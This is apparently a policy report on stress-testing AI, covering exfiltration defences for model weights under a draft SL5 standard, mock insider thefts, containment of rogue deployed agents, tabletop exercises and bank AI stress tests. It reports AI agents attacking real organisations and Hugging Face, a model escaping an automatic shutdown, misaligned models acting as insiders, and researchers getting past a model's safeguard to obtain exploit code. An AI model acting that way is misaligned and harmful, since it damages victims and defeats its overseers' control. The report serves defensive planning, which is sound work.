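NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) does not require owners of American nuclear plants to take measures specifically to protect them from attack or sabotage by an enemy, "whether a foreign government or other person". NRC officials told GAO that the rule was written with a possible Cuban attack on a Florida plant in mind. The agency did not use it to excuse plants from defending against al Qaeda, but it has treated some threats, such as attacks from the air, as beyond what private guards should have to handle.

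This division of labour makes sense for a power plant, because the armed forces would respond if Cuban troops landed in Florida. An AI developer has no such protection from a foreign intelligence service. The service can work through the company's staff, suppliers and software for months without sending anyone across a border, and by the time the government finds out, the weights may be abroad. An AI regulator that copied the 1967 rule would test developers against criminals but not against foreign intelligence services, the thieves that worry governments most.

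A different problem with requiring each company to stop that thief alone is that it may be impossible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft standard for the highest security level, describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. They spend years on the operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion and the help of a state's infrastructure. The task force behind the draft, which includes security staff from AI companies, aims to make it possible for developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

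Under the draft, the most sensitive computers would have no connection to any outside network. They would sit in windowless rooms built to the American government's standards for secret material, with shielding to stop radio signals escaping. Only people with the company's highest clearance could enter unescorted, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

One of the draft's protections is easy to express as arithmetic. Weights are large files, so a physical limit on how fast data can leave the room makes them slow to steal:

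time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ outgoing data rate

Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or a million megabytes. A thief can copy them all in under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but needs more than 11 days at one megabyte a second. If the company takes seven hours to notice the theft and cut the connection, the thief gets the whole model at the faster speed and about 2.5% of it at the slower one. Limiting the transfer speed works like the fences and barriers around a reactor, which delay attackers until the guards arrive.

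The draft also covers research secrets that would help a rival build a similar model. The limit does not fully protect these, because an employee could memorise some of them and walk out.

The draft relies on the company to judge its own security. Its chief security officer or a site's security manager decides whether the rooms meet the standard, whereas a government official would decide for the kind of rooms the draft copies. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough, and ask whether the government would have to help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

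A regulator could require developers to stop attackers in the first three classes by themselves, and still run exercises with state-level attackers to find out where those attackers succeed. A developer's failure in one of these exercises would lead to government help as well as demands on the company. If a foreign agency could defeat every developer but only the regulator's threat analysts knew it, nobody would have to act.

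### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear guards have an advantage that AI developers lack. In the earlier example, attackers must disable both pumps and the valve. If they have an even chance of destroying each one, and the chances are independent, they succeed with probability

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

or one time in eight. Every additional backup system makes the attack harder. A developer's copies of its weights work the other way round, because a thief needs only one. If a developer keeps the weights in 20 places, each with a 1% chance of theft in a given year, the chance that a thief gets at least one copy is

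1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18

or 18%. Each additional copy makes theft easier. An exercise that tested a developer's best-protected data centre would say little about the other 19 places, so a regulator would need a complete list of them before it chose where to attack.

Theft of an AI model is also harder to notice than theft of nuclear material. Two American factories handle enough highly enriched uranium that the NRC makes them defend against theft as well as sabotage. They keep an inventory of the material, so a theft would leave a gap in it, but copying a model leaves the original in place. A mock attack on a developer therefore has to continue after the theft, perhaps for several weeks, to test whether anyone notices.

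The threat from insiders is larger as well. The NRC requires plants to defend against attackers with an accomplice inside, but a frontier developer may have thousands of employees, many of whom need some access to its models to do their jobs. The SL5 draft sorts them into five levels, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. It also requires two people to approve critical operations on the weights.

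A regulator could test some of this directly. With the agreement of a few senior managers, it could ask an engineer to play the accomplice and request a copy of the weights under a pretext. The second approver might ask why, or approve the request because it came from a friend. The exercise would not show how many employees would help a foreign government for money or because of threats to their families.

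An AI developer's own model may be an attacker, and nuclear plants have no equivalent. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a distinct kind of insider but leave the specific defences for later versions of the draft. This attacker would also differ from company to company. All American nuclear plants can be tested against the same threat because the same terrorists could attack any of them. But the AI developer with the strongest model also has the strongest potential thief inside its network, so a test threat that suited most developers might be too weak for the leader.

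Finally, a nuclear plant's exercise happens inside its fence, whereas a developer's security boundary includes cloud companies, software suppliers and laptops in employees' homes. Real spies often start with a supplier, but mock spies would need its permission. The accidents in 2026, when misconfigured tests led models to attack real organisations, show why a regulator should get that permission in writing.

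### How a mock theft could work

A full SL5 attack would take years and up to $1 billion, so nobody could stage one as a test. The regulator could instead assume that the early stages had already succeeded, as a bank supervisor assumes a recession in a stress test. It could give the mock thieves a working password, an accomplice or a secret flaw in one of the developer's programs, and see how far they get. This would be much cheaper, and would test the defences against a capable attacker who is already inside.

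A scoring method like the one the NRC plans could limit such help to mock attackers. A password might count for one point, an accomplice three and a secret flaw four. A mock criminal gang might be allowed four points, enough for the password and the accomplice, or for the flaw alone. Mock spies might be allowed 12, enough for all three and a second flaw. Every developer would face attackers with the same point limits, even though developers' systems differ. The regulator should set the point values itself, because developers would have an interest in assigning high values to the most damaging items.

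To avoid putting the real weights at risk, the developer could store a decoy file of the same size, filled with random numbers, behind the same protections. The mock thieves would succeed if they got a complete copy of the decoy to a computer that the regulator controlled. To test defenses against sabotage, they could try to slip harmless marked documents into the training data. They would probably succeed at first, because the SL5 draft requires developers to screen outside data for hostile material but says that even the best available methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

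Mock hackers could also avoid the problem of advance notice. The NRC has to agree on a date so that two groups of armed people can meet safely, but hackers could begin at any time within a year, with only a few managers informed. Those managers would need a way to check quickly whether an intruder was part of the exercise, since staff might otherwise mistake a real thief for a fake one and ignore the theft.

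Few people outside governments have the experience to imitate a state's hackers convincingly. In nuclear exercises, active-duty soldiers help plan the mock attack and judge the attackers' performance, while contractors carry out the attack. Government hackers could do the same for AI, advising a private team on how a foreign intelligence service would proceed without revealing their own most secret methods.

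There is some support for a larger government role in protecting AI developers. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Mock attacks by a government-backed team would be a natural way to check whether the effort had worked. They could start well before it finished, because a developer benefits from learning that it has reached only SL2.

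Exercises would also compete with real emergencies for the same staff. The NRC suspended its own from September 2001 to February 2003, because guards were already on the highest alert and the agency's security specialists were busy responding to the September 11 attacks. The reasons were sound, but the plants went untested by the NRC when fear of an attack was greatest. An AI regulator could expect developers to ask for a similar suspension after every serious incident. It might allow a delay of a few weeks and set the new date when it grants the delay.

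## Do crisis exercises show whether a dangerous deployed model can be contained?

Force-on-force exercises at nuclear plants are operational exercises, in which people do what they would do in a real emergency. In an operational exercise at a software company, staff might lock a stolen account, switch off a server and restore lost data from a backup. In a tabletop exercise, they would only describe these steps.

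The best-documented AI crisis exercises of the past few years were discussions. They exposed gaps in plans and legal powers, but no participant had to stop a running model. Several real events in 2026 are better evidence of whether a developer could do so.

### Containing a hosted model

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can stop answering those requests, so in principle it can contain the model. It would have to:

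- detect the problem, through monitoring software, a customer's complaint or a phone call from a victim
- decide what to do, which requires someone who is awake and has the authority to act
- restrict access, by blocking one customer or all of them, including those who buy the model through a cloud company
- stop running agents, including any tasks already under way
- notify the victims, the cloud companies and the government.

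Containment time covers the first four steps, but restricting access to the model does not always complete the fourth. An agent that has broken into a hospital's network may have left an ordinary program there that deletes files. The program does not need the model, so it keeps running after the developer has blocked every account. Often only the hospital can remove it, which is a good reason to notify victims early.

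Deciding is harder than it looks, because alarms can be false. Suppose that cutting off every customer for a night would cost the developer $20 million, and that it would prevent an attack costing hospitals $400 million. Judged by money alone, the developer should cut everyone off if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds

20 ÷ 400 = 0.05

or 5%. Blocking only the suspicious customer might cost $40,000, which is worth it at a chance of one in 10,000. An engineer should therefore block one customer on the slightest suspicion, and everyone on a suspicion that is probably wrong. Few engineers would dare do the second without a written rule, because the $20 million loss is certain and falls on their employer.

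The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the warning signs. The term "loss of control" has since entered law and regulation, including a California statute and the EU Code of Practice. But Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that officials have to act without a shared understanding of what it means.

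The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale of severity. Level 2 covers isolated, sporadic incidents among a model's users, while level 4 covers widespread incidents, signs that a model is strategically hiding its behaviour, and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. The scale would help analysts follow a trend over months, but it is less useful to an engineer responding to an incident in progress. On its first night, the hospital attack would be an isolated incident, as in level 2, but would also have caused measurable harm, as in level 4.

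Developers have worked on different steps. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing an alarm concerns the decision to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic has focused more on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on automatic shutdown. Its monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour and stall risky actions. A company needs both detection and shutdown, since a fast shutdown depends on an alarm that triggers it.

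### Government exercises

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held its first AI tabletop exercise with private companies in June 2024. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia to work through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia took part, along with the FBI, the National Security Agency and the defence and justice departments. A second exercise, with companies that use AI to run critical infrastructure, tested a draft handbook for cooperation in such incidents.

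Three of the four objectives in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* concern information sharing, so the exercises mainly tested notification. The fourth was to examine how companies respond to a multi-stage incident. Lucas, in *Thoughts*, a blog post about the tabletop, praised CISA's handling of it but found "information sharing" too broad a problem. He wanted to know which facts each party lacked and what would persuade another party to share them. In the hospital attack, for example, the developer would need the hospital's records of which computers had connected to its network, and the hospital's lawyers might hesitate to release them.

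The 2024 exercises are now dated. Some of the companies that took part described them as practice for attacks on AI systems, but in the incidents of 2026, AI systems carried out the attacks. An exercise that France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, ran at the AI Action Summit in February 2025 has the same limitation, because its players have to protect AI systems from people. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) describes the scenario, which involves an invented airport and its AI supplier. Before the exercise starts, hackers working for a state have secretly corrupted an AI system's training data so that they can later trigger a hidden fault. Other hackers attack a finance company.

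Canada's exercise dealt with strategy. In spring 2025, the Privy Council Office, which advises the prime minister, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, spent a full day on possible futures for AI and national security. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* treats the findings as preliminary and urges governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately.

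According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a Chinese national standards committee drafted an emergency response guide for generative AI services in December 2024 and issued the final version in September 2025. Examiners can test a company against a guide like this, though the guide is not itself an exercise.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency

RAND, the research organisation that also defined the security levels in the previous section, has gone furthest in simulating an AI that nobody controls. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one tabletop exercise, starting in spring 2025. RAND funded the work from its own income and from gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both known for funding work on AI risk. RAND says donors have no influence over its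 findings.

In each run, between 11 and 14 people played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. The game took two hours and required no preparation. In the first half, a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents did not communicate. They were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

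The players' choices depended on who they thought was responsible. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. A terrorist attack would call for a broad coalition that included China, and a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. Some measures made sense in every case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

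Players in all four runs wanted to shut down infected machines, but doubted that the government could do it well. They did not know which machines were most at risk or what to unplug first, and would have needed help from the manufacturers, some of them abroad. Several suggested building physical off-switches into the machines, since a compromised machine might ignore a remote command. In two runs, players worried about security and civil rights if many products had such switches. Players also thought that the government lacked the experts to analyse a rogue model quickly and would have to borrow them from AI companies.

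These are the judgements of informed people, not measurements. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts filled the rest. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues mention no participants from AI companies, who are the people most likely to know whether a shutdown would work.

The scenario also starts too late to test containment by a developer. By the time the players learn what they are facing, the agents have spread across the world, and many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. No player had the chance to block an account on the first night. Acting that early matters because, according to Somani and colleagues, containment may not work once an AI system has gained significant control over resources.

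RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* counts hundreds of such simulations. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists the capabilities the government would need in a biological weapons scenario, including better biological surveillance and a way to track the spread of dangerous AI. Such lists are useful for setting budgets, but a developer could help produce one without showing that it could contain a dangerous model.

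### The companies' own planning

Axios reported on the companies' private scenario planning on 9 October 2026, in a story that the Lebanese news site Ya Libnan reprinted. Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers expected the catastrophe they were planning for to be a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months. Anthropic declined to comment.

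The planning that Axios describes is mostly political. It assumes that Democrats gain ground in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut down AI. The companies' main response is to educate members of Congress to influence the laws that follow. This is ordinary corporate planning, and it would not help anyone block an account.

OpenAI also runs its own exercises, in which teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", a spokesperson told Axios. This description fits a tabletop exercise, but it is unclear whether the exercises include shutdown.

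Axios mentions that a crisis could start with a swarm of agents escaping from a company's test environment or with someone misusing a model that is already on sale. A company would need to practise both, because its engineers would have to stop their own agents in the first case and find the customer responsible among perhaps millions in the second.

### What a discussion can find

A tabletop exercise is stronger evidence when it goes badly than when it goes well. Any gap it exposes, such as confusion over who can order a shutdown, will remain in a real emergency. RAND's players found several such gaps in a few hours, at very little cost. But even if everyone gives the right answer in the exercise, the company may still fail in a real emergency, for example because the duty engineer's password has expired or the shutdown command reaches only one of its two cloud providers.

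Tabletop exercises are also a weak test of whether staff would detect an emergency, since a facilitator usually announces it. Participants are generally awake, rested and senior. An executive who orders a $20 million shutdown in a meeting room has not shown that a junior engineer would do it alone at night, or that the chief executive would support the engineer the next morning. An unannounced operational exercise can test some of this, but the engineer may suspect a drill, which makes the order easier to give.

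### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two deployed models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide overnight. Anthropic restored them about two weeks later. TechCentral notes that the controls stretched a legal regime designed for physical goods to cover a cloud service.

According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers whose discovery prompted the order got past the safeguard by asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified weaknesses and in one case wrote code that could exploit them. Anthropic responded that less capable rival models could do the same.

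The suspension is the best available evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from everyone. But it was much easier than containing an attack, because the researchers had already found the problem, the government made the decision, and no agents were operating outside anyone's control. Taking a night to withdraw a model could also be too slow. In the hospital scenario, 20 hospitals would have lost access to their records by 8 a.m.

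Without a way to shut down only the dangerous systems, which RAND's players had wanted, the June order cut off customers who had done nothing wrong from both models for two weeks. A regulator could test whether a developer can make a narrower shutdown by asking it to block one kind of use, such as writing code that exploits security flaws, while keeping its other services running. The regulator would also have to say who decides that a suspended model is safe to return, and on what evidence. Tabletop exercises tend to stop once someone orders a shutdown, but in June the argument over restoring access took longer than the shutdown itself.

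The source of a suspension order also matters. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that export controls had become "a standing policy tool" that the government could use against any inconvenient company. A plan agreed in advance could set out the grounds for a suspension, but TechCentral points out that a determined administration could still use export controls outside it.

### OpenAI's pauses

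In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

The second pause followed the incident of 20 September, in which the automatic shutdown failed. According to Freedom Bunker's *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026), OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models while it checked its fixes and ran more tests. (Tools here are things like web browsers and programs that a model can operate.)

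These pauses show that a developer will sometimes give up valuable work for safety, which sceptics could reasonably have doubted. They are weak evidence about emergency response, because OpenAI could choose when to stop its own training and didn't have to cut off customers in the middle of a task. The September incident is more informative, because someone had to stop a model while it was misbehaving. The next table compares it with the Fable 5 suspension and the two tabletops with the fullest public descriptions.

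| | Detect | Decide | Restrict access | Stop running agents | Notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American government tabletops, 2024 | Not a stated aim | Discussed | Not a stated aim | Not a stated aim | Main subject |
| Robot Insurgency tabletop, 2025 | Facilitator announced the attack | Discussed, from the government's side | Discussed | Discussed | Partly discussed |
| Fable 5 suspension, June 2026 | Outside researchers found the flaw | Commerce secretary | Overnight, worldwide | No rogue agents | No agreed procedure |
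| OpenAI incident, 20 September 2026 | Alert within 15 minutes | Staff acknowledged the alert three minutes later | No customers involved | Automatic shutdown failed, and a person stopped the run after two and a half more hours | Public by 25 September |

None of the four required anyone to stop agents working for a paying customer, which is the situation in the hospital scenario. A discussion would probably also have missed the September failure, because anyone describing OpenAI's procedure beforehand would have said, correctly, that the system shut runs down automatically.

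### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so that anyone can run the models on their own computers. The developer can't cut off people who run their own copies, because their requests never reach it. Removing the weights from a website prevents new downloads from that site but doesn't affect existing copies. Nobody has a full list of who holds those copies, and users can rename them, alter them or remove their safeguards.

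If 10,000 people have downloaded a model that turns out to be dangerous and 99% of them agree to delete it, 100 people still have copies and can make more. Those most likely to refuse are also the ones who want the model for something harmful. A hosted model becomes just as hard to recall if a thief copies its weights.

Partial containment is still possible. Many people use published models through cloud companies, which can block the models, and a large model needs expensive computers that its users often rent. A developer could warn the cloud companies and tell defenders how to recognise an attack by the model. But the five steps then depend mostly on other organisations, and nobody is in charge of them. Somani and colleagues add that detection is harder because people can use and modify these models with little oversight.

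There is also a security argument for publishing weights. TechCentral reports that Tang Jie, who founded the Chinese developer Zhipu, believes security comes from broad access to models rather than technical barriers. Defenders can study a published model and use it to find their own weaknesses. According to Axios, most cybersecurity professionals think AI is the only practical defence against harmful uses of models that people can already download. Freedom Bunker points out that relying on AI for defence suits companies that sell it.

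A containment time therefore makes sense in a stress test only for hosted models. The developer of a downloadable model would have to show before releasing it that nobody could use it to cause a disaster. If the developer is wrong, everyone else has to cope with the result. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework for loss-of-control incidents that pairs response with resilience, meaning infrastructure and institutions that can withstand an AI nobody can stop.

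### Making preparation compulsory

Most AI exercises so far have been voluntary. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has proposed a law that would force developers to prepare. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) bases the proposal on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms.

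Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a national security case, which is a safety case limited to threats such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. The developer might argue that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training to find and exploit software flaws. The evidence could be a study comparing how such people perform with and without the model.

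Ortega would count any event that weakens a claim in the case as an incident. The OECD, by contrast, calls an event a serious hazard if it "could plausibly lead to" certain harms. If a developer learned that someone was using its model to overload a water plant's computers, staff on the night shift might not know whether a disaster was plausible. Under Ortega's definition, they could check whether the event weakened one of the company's claims. Nobody has to be hurt for an event to count. In 2024 a nuclear plant had to report that a backup containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

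The developer would have to tell a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest, through a contact point staffed around the clock. The agency would then organise containment if necessary. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) gives the example of a customer using a model to help make a biological weapon, in which case the agency would bring together experts on AI security, bioweapons and pandemics.

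Twenty-four hours is half the shortest deadline in the EU Code, but it is still slow for agents that act every few minutes. Nuclear plants have deadlines of one to 24 hours, depending on how serious the event is, and AI developers could have a similar range. Response times also vary widely in Ortega's historical examples. The American aviation authority closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center, while the partial evacuation around the Three Mile Island nuclear plant came about 56 hours after the accident. Aviation officials could act quickly partly because they were already in contact with the pilots, and a developer has a similar link to a hosted model.

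After an incident, the agency could investigate the cause, with access to the model and the developer's documents, and could require changes from every relevant developer, not only the one that had the incident. For instance, if the agency traced a failed shutdown to a faulty design, it could make other developers check for the same fault.

Ortega acknowledges that the definition rewards companies for claiming as little as possible, since a case with few claims produces few incidents. He suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on some broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The Amazon researchers' discovery would probably have weakened that claim, so Anthropic would have had to report it, and both sides would have had a procedure to follow. The September incident at OpenAI would not have counted because the proposal covers only publicly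 released models, though Ortega notes that developers could in principle write cases for internal use too. He leaves open whether the regime should apply to models that anyone can download.

The proposal does not require exercises, but its definition of an incident would include a drill that weakens a claim in a developer's case. If a developer claimed that it could stop all its agents within 30 minutes and a drill took three hours, it would have to report the result. The agency would then learn of the fault before an attack exposed it. However, a company that must report every failed drill has a reason to run easy ones, or none. If the law relied on drills, the agency would have to set their dates and difficulty itself.

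## What would banks and other users of AI be tested on?

Financial regulators already set the dates and difficulty of exercises for the firms they supervise, so they can add AI to a scenario without waiting for a new law. This largely explains why the most developed official plans for AI stress tests concern deployers, particularly banks. Supervisors can also ask whether a bank could keep making payments if its AI system failed, which is the sort of question they already ask and doesn't require them to judge the system itself.

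### The British plans

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed AI stress tests in a speech in October 2024. In April 2025 the central bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, listed four areas to watch: AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers, AI in trading, dependence on AI suppliers, and attackers who use AI. The committee thought stress tests would help it understand the risks.

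The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026) pointed out that neither the Bank of England nor the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran cyber or market stress tests specific to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The MPs on the committee said both regulators must run such tests, and accused them of a "wait and see" approach.

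In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the accusation. Her letter of 1 April described work on scenarios for how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy, and on simulations of AI agents trading in financial markets. The Bank of England was also working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests. She did not promise a separate AI stress test.

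The main operational test is the Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test. The round that began in April 2026 concerns the failure of a cloud company, with findings due in summer 2027, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. Firms take part voluntarily in this exploratory exercise, which looks for weaknesses across the sector and has no pass mark like the American capital ratio.

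Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England announced in November that the next round will include frontier AI. In December, financial authorities were due to practise coordinating their responses to several AI incidents at once. An industry-wide simulation in October had dealt with the loss of a global cloud provider. More than two years after Breeden's speech, the first round with a frontier AI scenario had not yet begun, so the MPs had some reason to be impatient.

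### Many firms making the same mistake

Suppose ten banks each rely on an AI model that has a 1% chance of making a serious error in a given year. If the models are different and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten banks go wrong in the same year is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

which is effectively never. If all ten use the same model, the chance is 1%. On average, 0.1 banks a year are in trouble in both cases, and a test of any one bank would give the same result. A supervisor would have to test the ten together, or at least ask each of them which model it uses.

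Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve System economists writing in a personal capacity, make this argument more generally in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They argue that adding more agents does not dilute the risk from the one model they all run on, and that monitoring cannot remove that risk either, so regulators would have to limit dependence on a shared model in advance. For irreversible harm, this conclusion rests partly on the assumption that no reviewer can catch the action in time. Their numbers are only illustrative. But if they are right, testing how well banks respond to a faulty model matters less than finding out how many of them use it.

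Trading agents might also cause trouble by reacting to events in the same way. If prices fall and many agents sell, prices fall further. The Bank of England is working with foreign counterparts on the simulations Breeden described, which should show when this is likely and whether giving the agents different goals would help. She also wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the financial system, though this could change quickly. The simulations therefore have to rely on guesses about which models firms will use and what instructions firms will give them.

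Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, try to estimate how much AI trading would amplify a crash:

r = φρβ ÷ λ′

M = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

Here φ is the share of investors who rely on AI, and ρ measures how similar their AI systems' signals are. β is the strength of a feedback loop in which AI predictions move prices and those prices then affect what the AI is predicting. λ′ is how far a trade moves the price. M is the multiplier on losses in an extreme event. Without the feedback loop, β is zero and M is 1, so similar signals make prices more volatile but do not multiply extreme losses.

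Meng and Chen estimate φ at about 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, and put r between 0.15 and 0.35. M is then between 1 ÷ 0.85 = 1.18 and 1 ÷ 0.65 = 1.54, so losses would be 18% to 54% larger. A supervisor could use this to make a scenario harsher, for example by raising a $10 billion trading loss to between $11.8 billion and $15.4 billion. The multiplier grows faster as r rises, and would be 2.2 at an r of 0.55.

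The estimates rest partly on 99.5 million holdings that 10,957 American investment managers reported to their regulator between 2013 and 2024. Meng and Chen use simulations mainly as a check. But the managers report what they own, not whether an AI system chose it. The 70% figure is based on how similar their portfolios have become, and portfolios can converge for other reasons, such as many managers buying the same technology shares. The reports are also quarterly, so they would not show a crash that lasted only an hour.

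The theory also has a problem. Meng and Chen define λ as the inverse of market depth, and it falls as more investors adopt AI. A lower λ should mean a deeper market, in which each trade moves the price less, but they conclude that AI makes markets shallower. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the 18% to 54% range is a rough guide for writing scenarios but not a basis for setting a bank's capital.

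### A supplier that fails or is compromised

In October 2025 a cloud outage affected numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. An AI supplier could fail in the same way. In a stress test, a bank would have to show that it could switch to another model, or that its staff could assess loans and check for fraud by hand. Doing this work by hand would be harder if the bank had let most of those staff go.

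If an attacker corrupts the model instead, it keeps running but gives wrong answers, such as failing to flag one gang's fraudulent payments, so nobody has a reason to switch to the backup. Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, warns that such an attack can damage a bank's decisions for weeks before a supervisor could measure the losses. An examiner might test for this by planting a harmless fault in a copy of the bank's fraud system and timing how long staff take to notice.

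Leytes simulates how trouble at one AI vendor might spread, using an invented system of 60 vendors and 220 banks:

- A compromised vendor can infect any other vendor that shares a client bank with it. Vendors recover as they fix the flaw.
- Each infected vendor may disrupt its client banks. The risk is greater for banks that depend more on AI and on that vendor.
- A badly disrupted bank passes losses to other banks with financial exposure to it, and a bank fails if the losses use up too much of its capital.

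Leytes ran 150 simulations, six for each vendor where the trouble started. Losses were usually close to zero when it started at one of the least critical vendors. When it started at a top-tier vendor, the average loss was about 8.3 times as large as for a middle-tier vendor, although top-tier vendors were only about 3.1 times as critical on his scale. That would be a reason for supervisors to concentrate on a few top-tier vendors.

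Much of this result follows from Leytes's choice to give the more critical vendors more client banks. His rule for infection is also doubtful, since a breach at one software company does not normally spread to another just because they share a customer. Under this rule, nearly every other vendor is exposed to the largest one, which serves 194 of the 220 simulated banks. He also treats an outage, a corrupted model and stolen data as the same event, although banks would need quite different responses to them.

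All the data are synthetic, and Leytes, who works for the financial-crime software company NICE Actimize, warns against treating the numbers as forecasts for any real institution. His model is more useful for identifying what data a supervisor would need to collect, such as which AI vendors each bank uses, how heavily it uses them, and how long each vendor takes to fix a flaw.

### A cyberattack with help from AI

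A bank could suffer this attack without using any AI. In July, Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, told the chair of the Treasury Committee that the Financial Policy Committee had considered three scenarios (Bailey, 2026, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*). The scenarios depend on how quickly firms fix their software, whether AI improves more at attack or defence, and how soon criminals and hostile states get the best models. Bailey expects firms to have many more flaws to fix in all three.

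The repairs could themselves cause outages. Suppose that one software update in 500 causes an outage. A bank that installs 100 updates a month would have an outage about every five months, while one that installs 1,000 would have about two a month. If several banks rush to install the same faulty update, customers of all of them could lose access to their accounts on the same day, even without an attack.

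Bailey thinks that frontier AI means a "severe but plausible" scenario should now be harsher. He wants tests to give more weight to attacks that disrupt many firms at once. In an earlier round, the Bank of England found that firms needed to understand better what disconnecting from another firm involves. A bank that cuts its link to an infected competitor protects itself, but it also stops payments between their customers. If every bank does this, the disconnections could cause as much disruption as the attack.

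Regulators are also asking banks to plan for an attack that succeeds. According to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026), Breeden said in October that it was no longer enough to assume attackers would fail. In his letter, Bailey suggests that the most important systems might need either a "bare metal rebuild" (reinstalling everything from scratch in an isolated environment) or a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service. An examiner can time either one, so a test could limit the hours a bank takes to restore payments, much as it could limit a developer's containment time.

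Other deployers could take a similar test. For the hospital attack described earlier, an examiner could ask each hospital how long it could treat patients using paper records and how quickly it could restore its files. Bailey points out that banks depend on energy and telecoms companies, so a test limited to finance would leave out some of the most likely causes of a bank's failure.

### A fall in AI share prices

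The losses in this scenario are financial, as in an ordinary bank stress test. The Bank of England's July analysis found that a hypothetical fall in AI shares could reduce British GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). An initial fall could cause further falls because many investors hold the same few shares and have borrowed to buy them.

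A version of this scenario is already being tested. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) describes a system-wide exercise on private markets, meaning loans and investments that do not trade on public exchanges. The exercise, which should finish in 2027, assumes a deep global recession in which AI companies lose value and AI development slows. The next exercise may focus on AI, though people familiar with the discussions said nothing was settled.

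A fall in share prices could also cause one of the other emergencies. AI companies are borrowing heavily, and the Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* called their financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". If investors stopped lending, a developer might have to close a service that banks rely on while those banks were losing money on the developer's debt. A scenario combining the two would be harsher than either alone, and probably more realistic.

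### Would these tests reach the developers?

Each of these tests examines the bank, but some information about the developer would come out along the way.

| Scenario | What it could reveal about a developer | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Many firms make the same mistake | How many firms depend on its model | Whether the developer could have caught the error |
| A supplier fails or is compromised | Whether it warns and helps its customers | How easily a thief or saboteur could get in |
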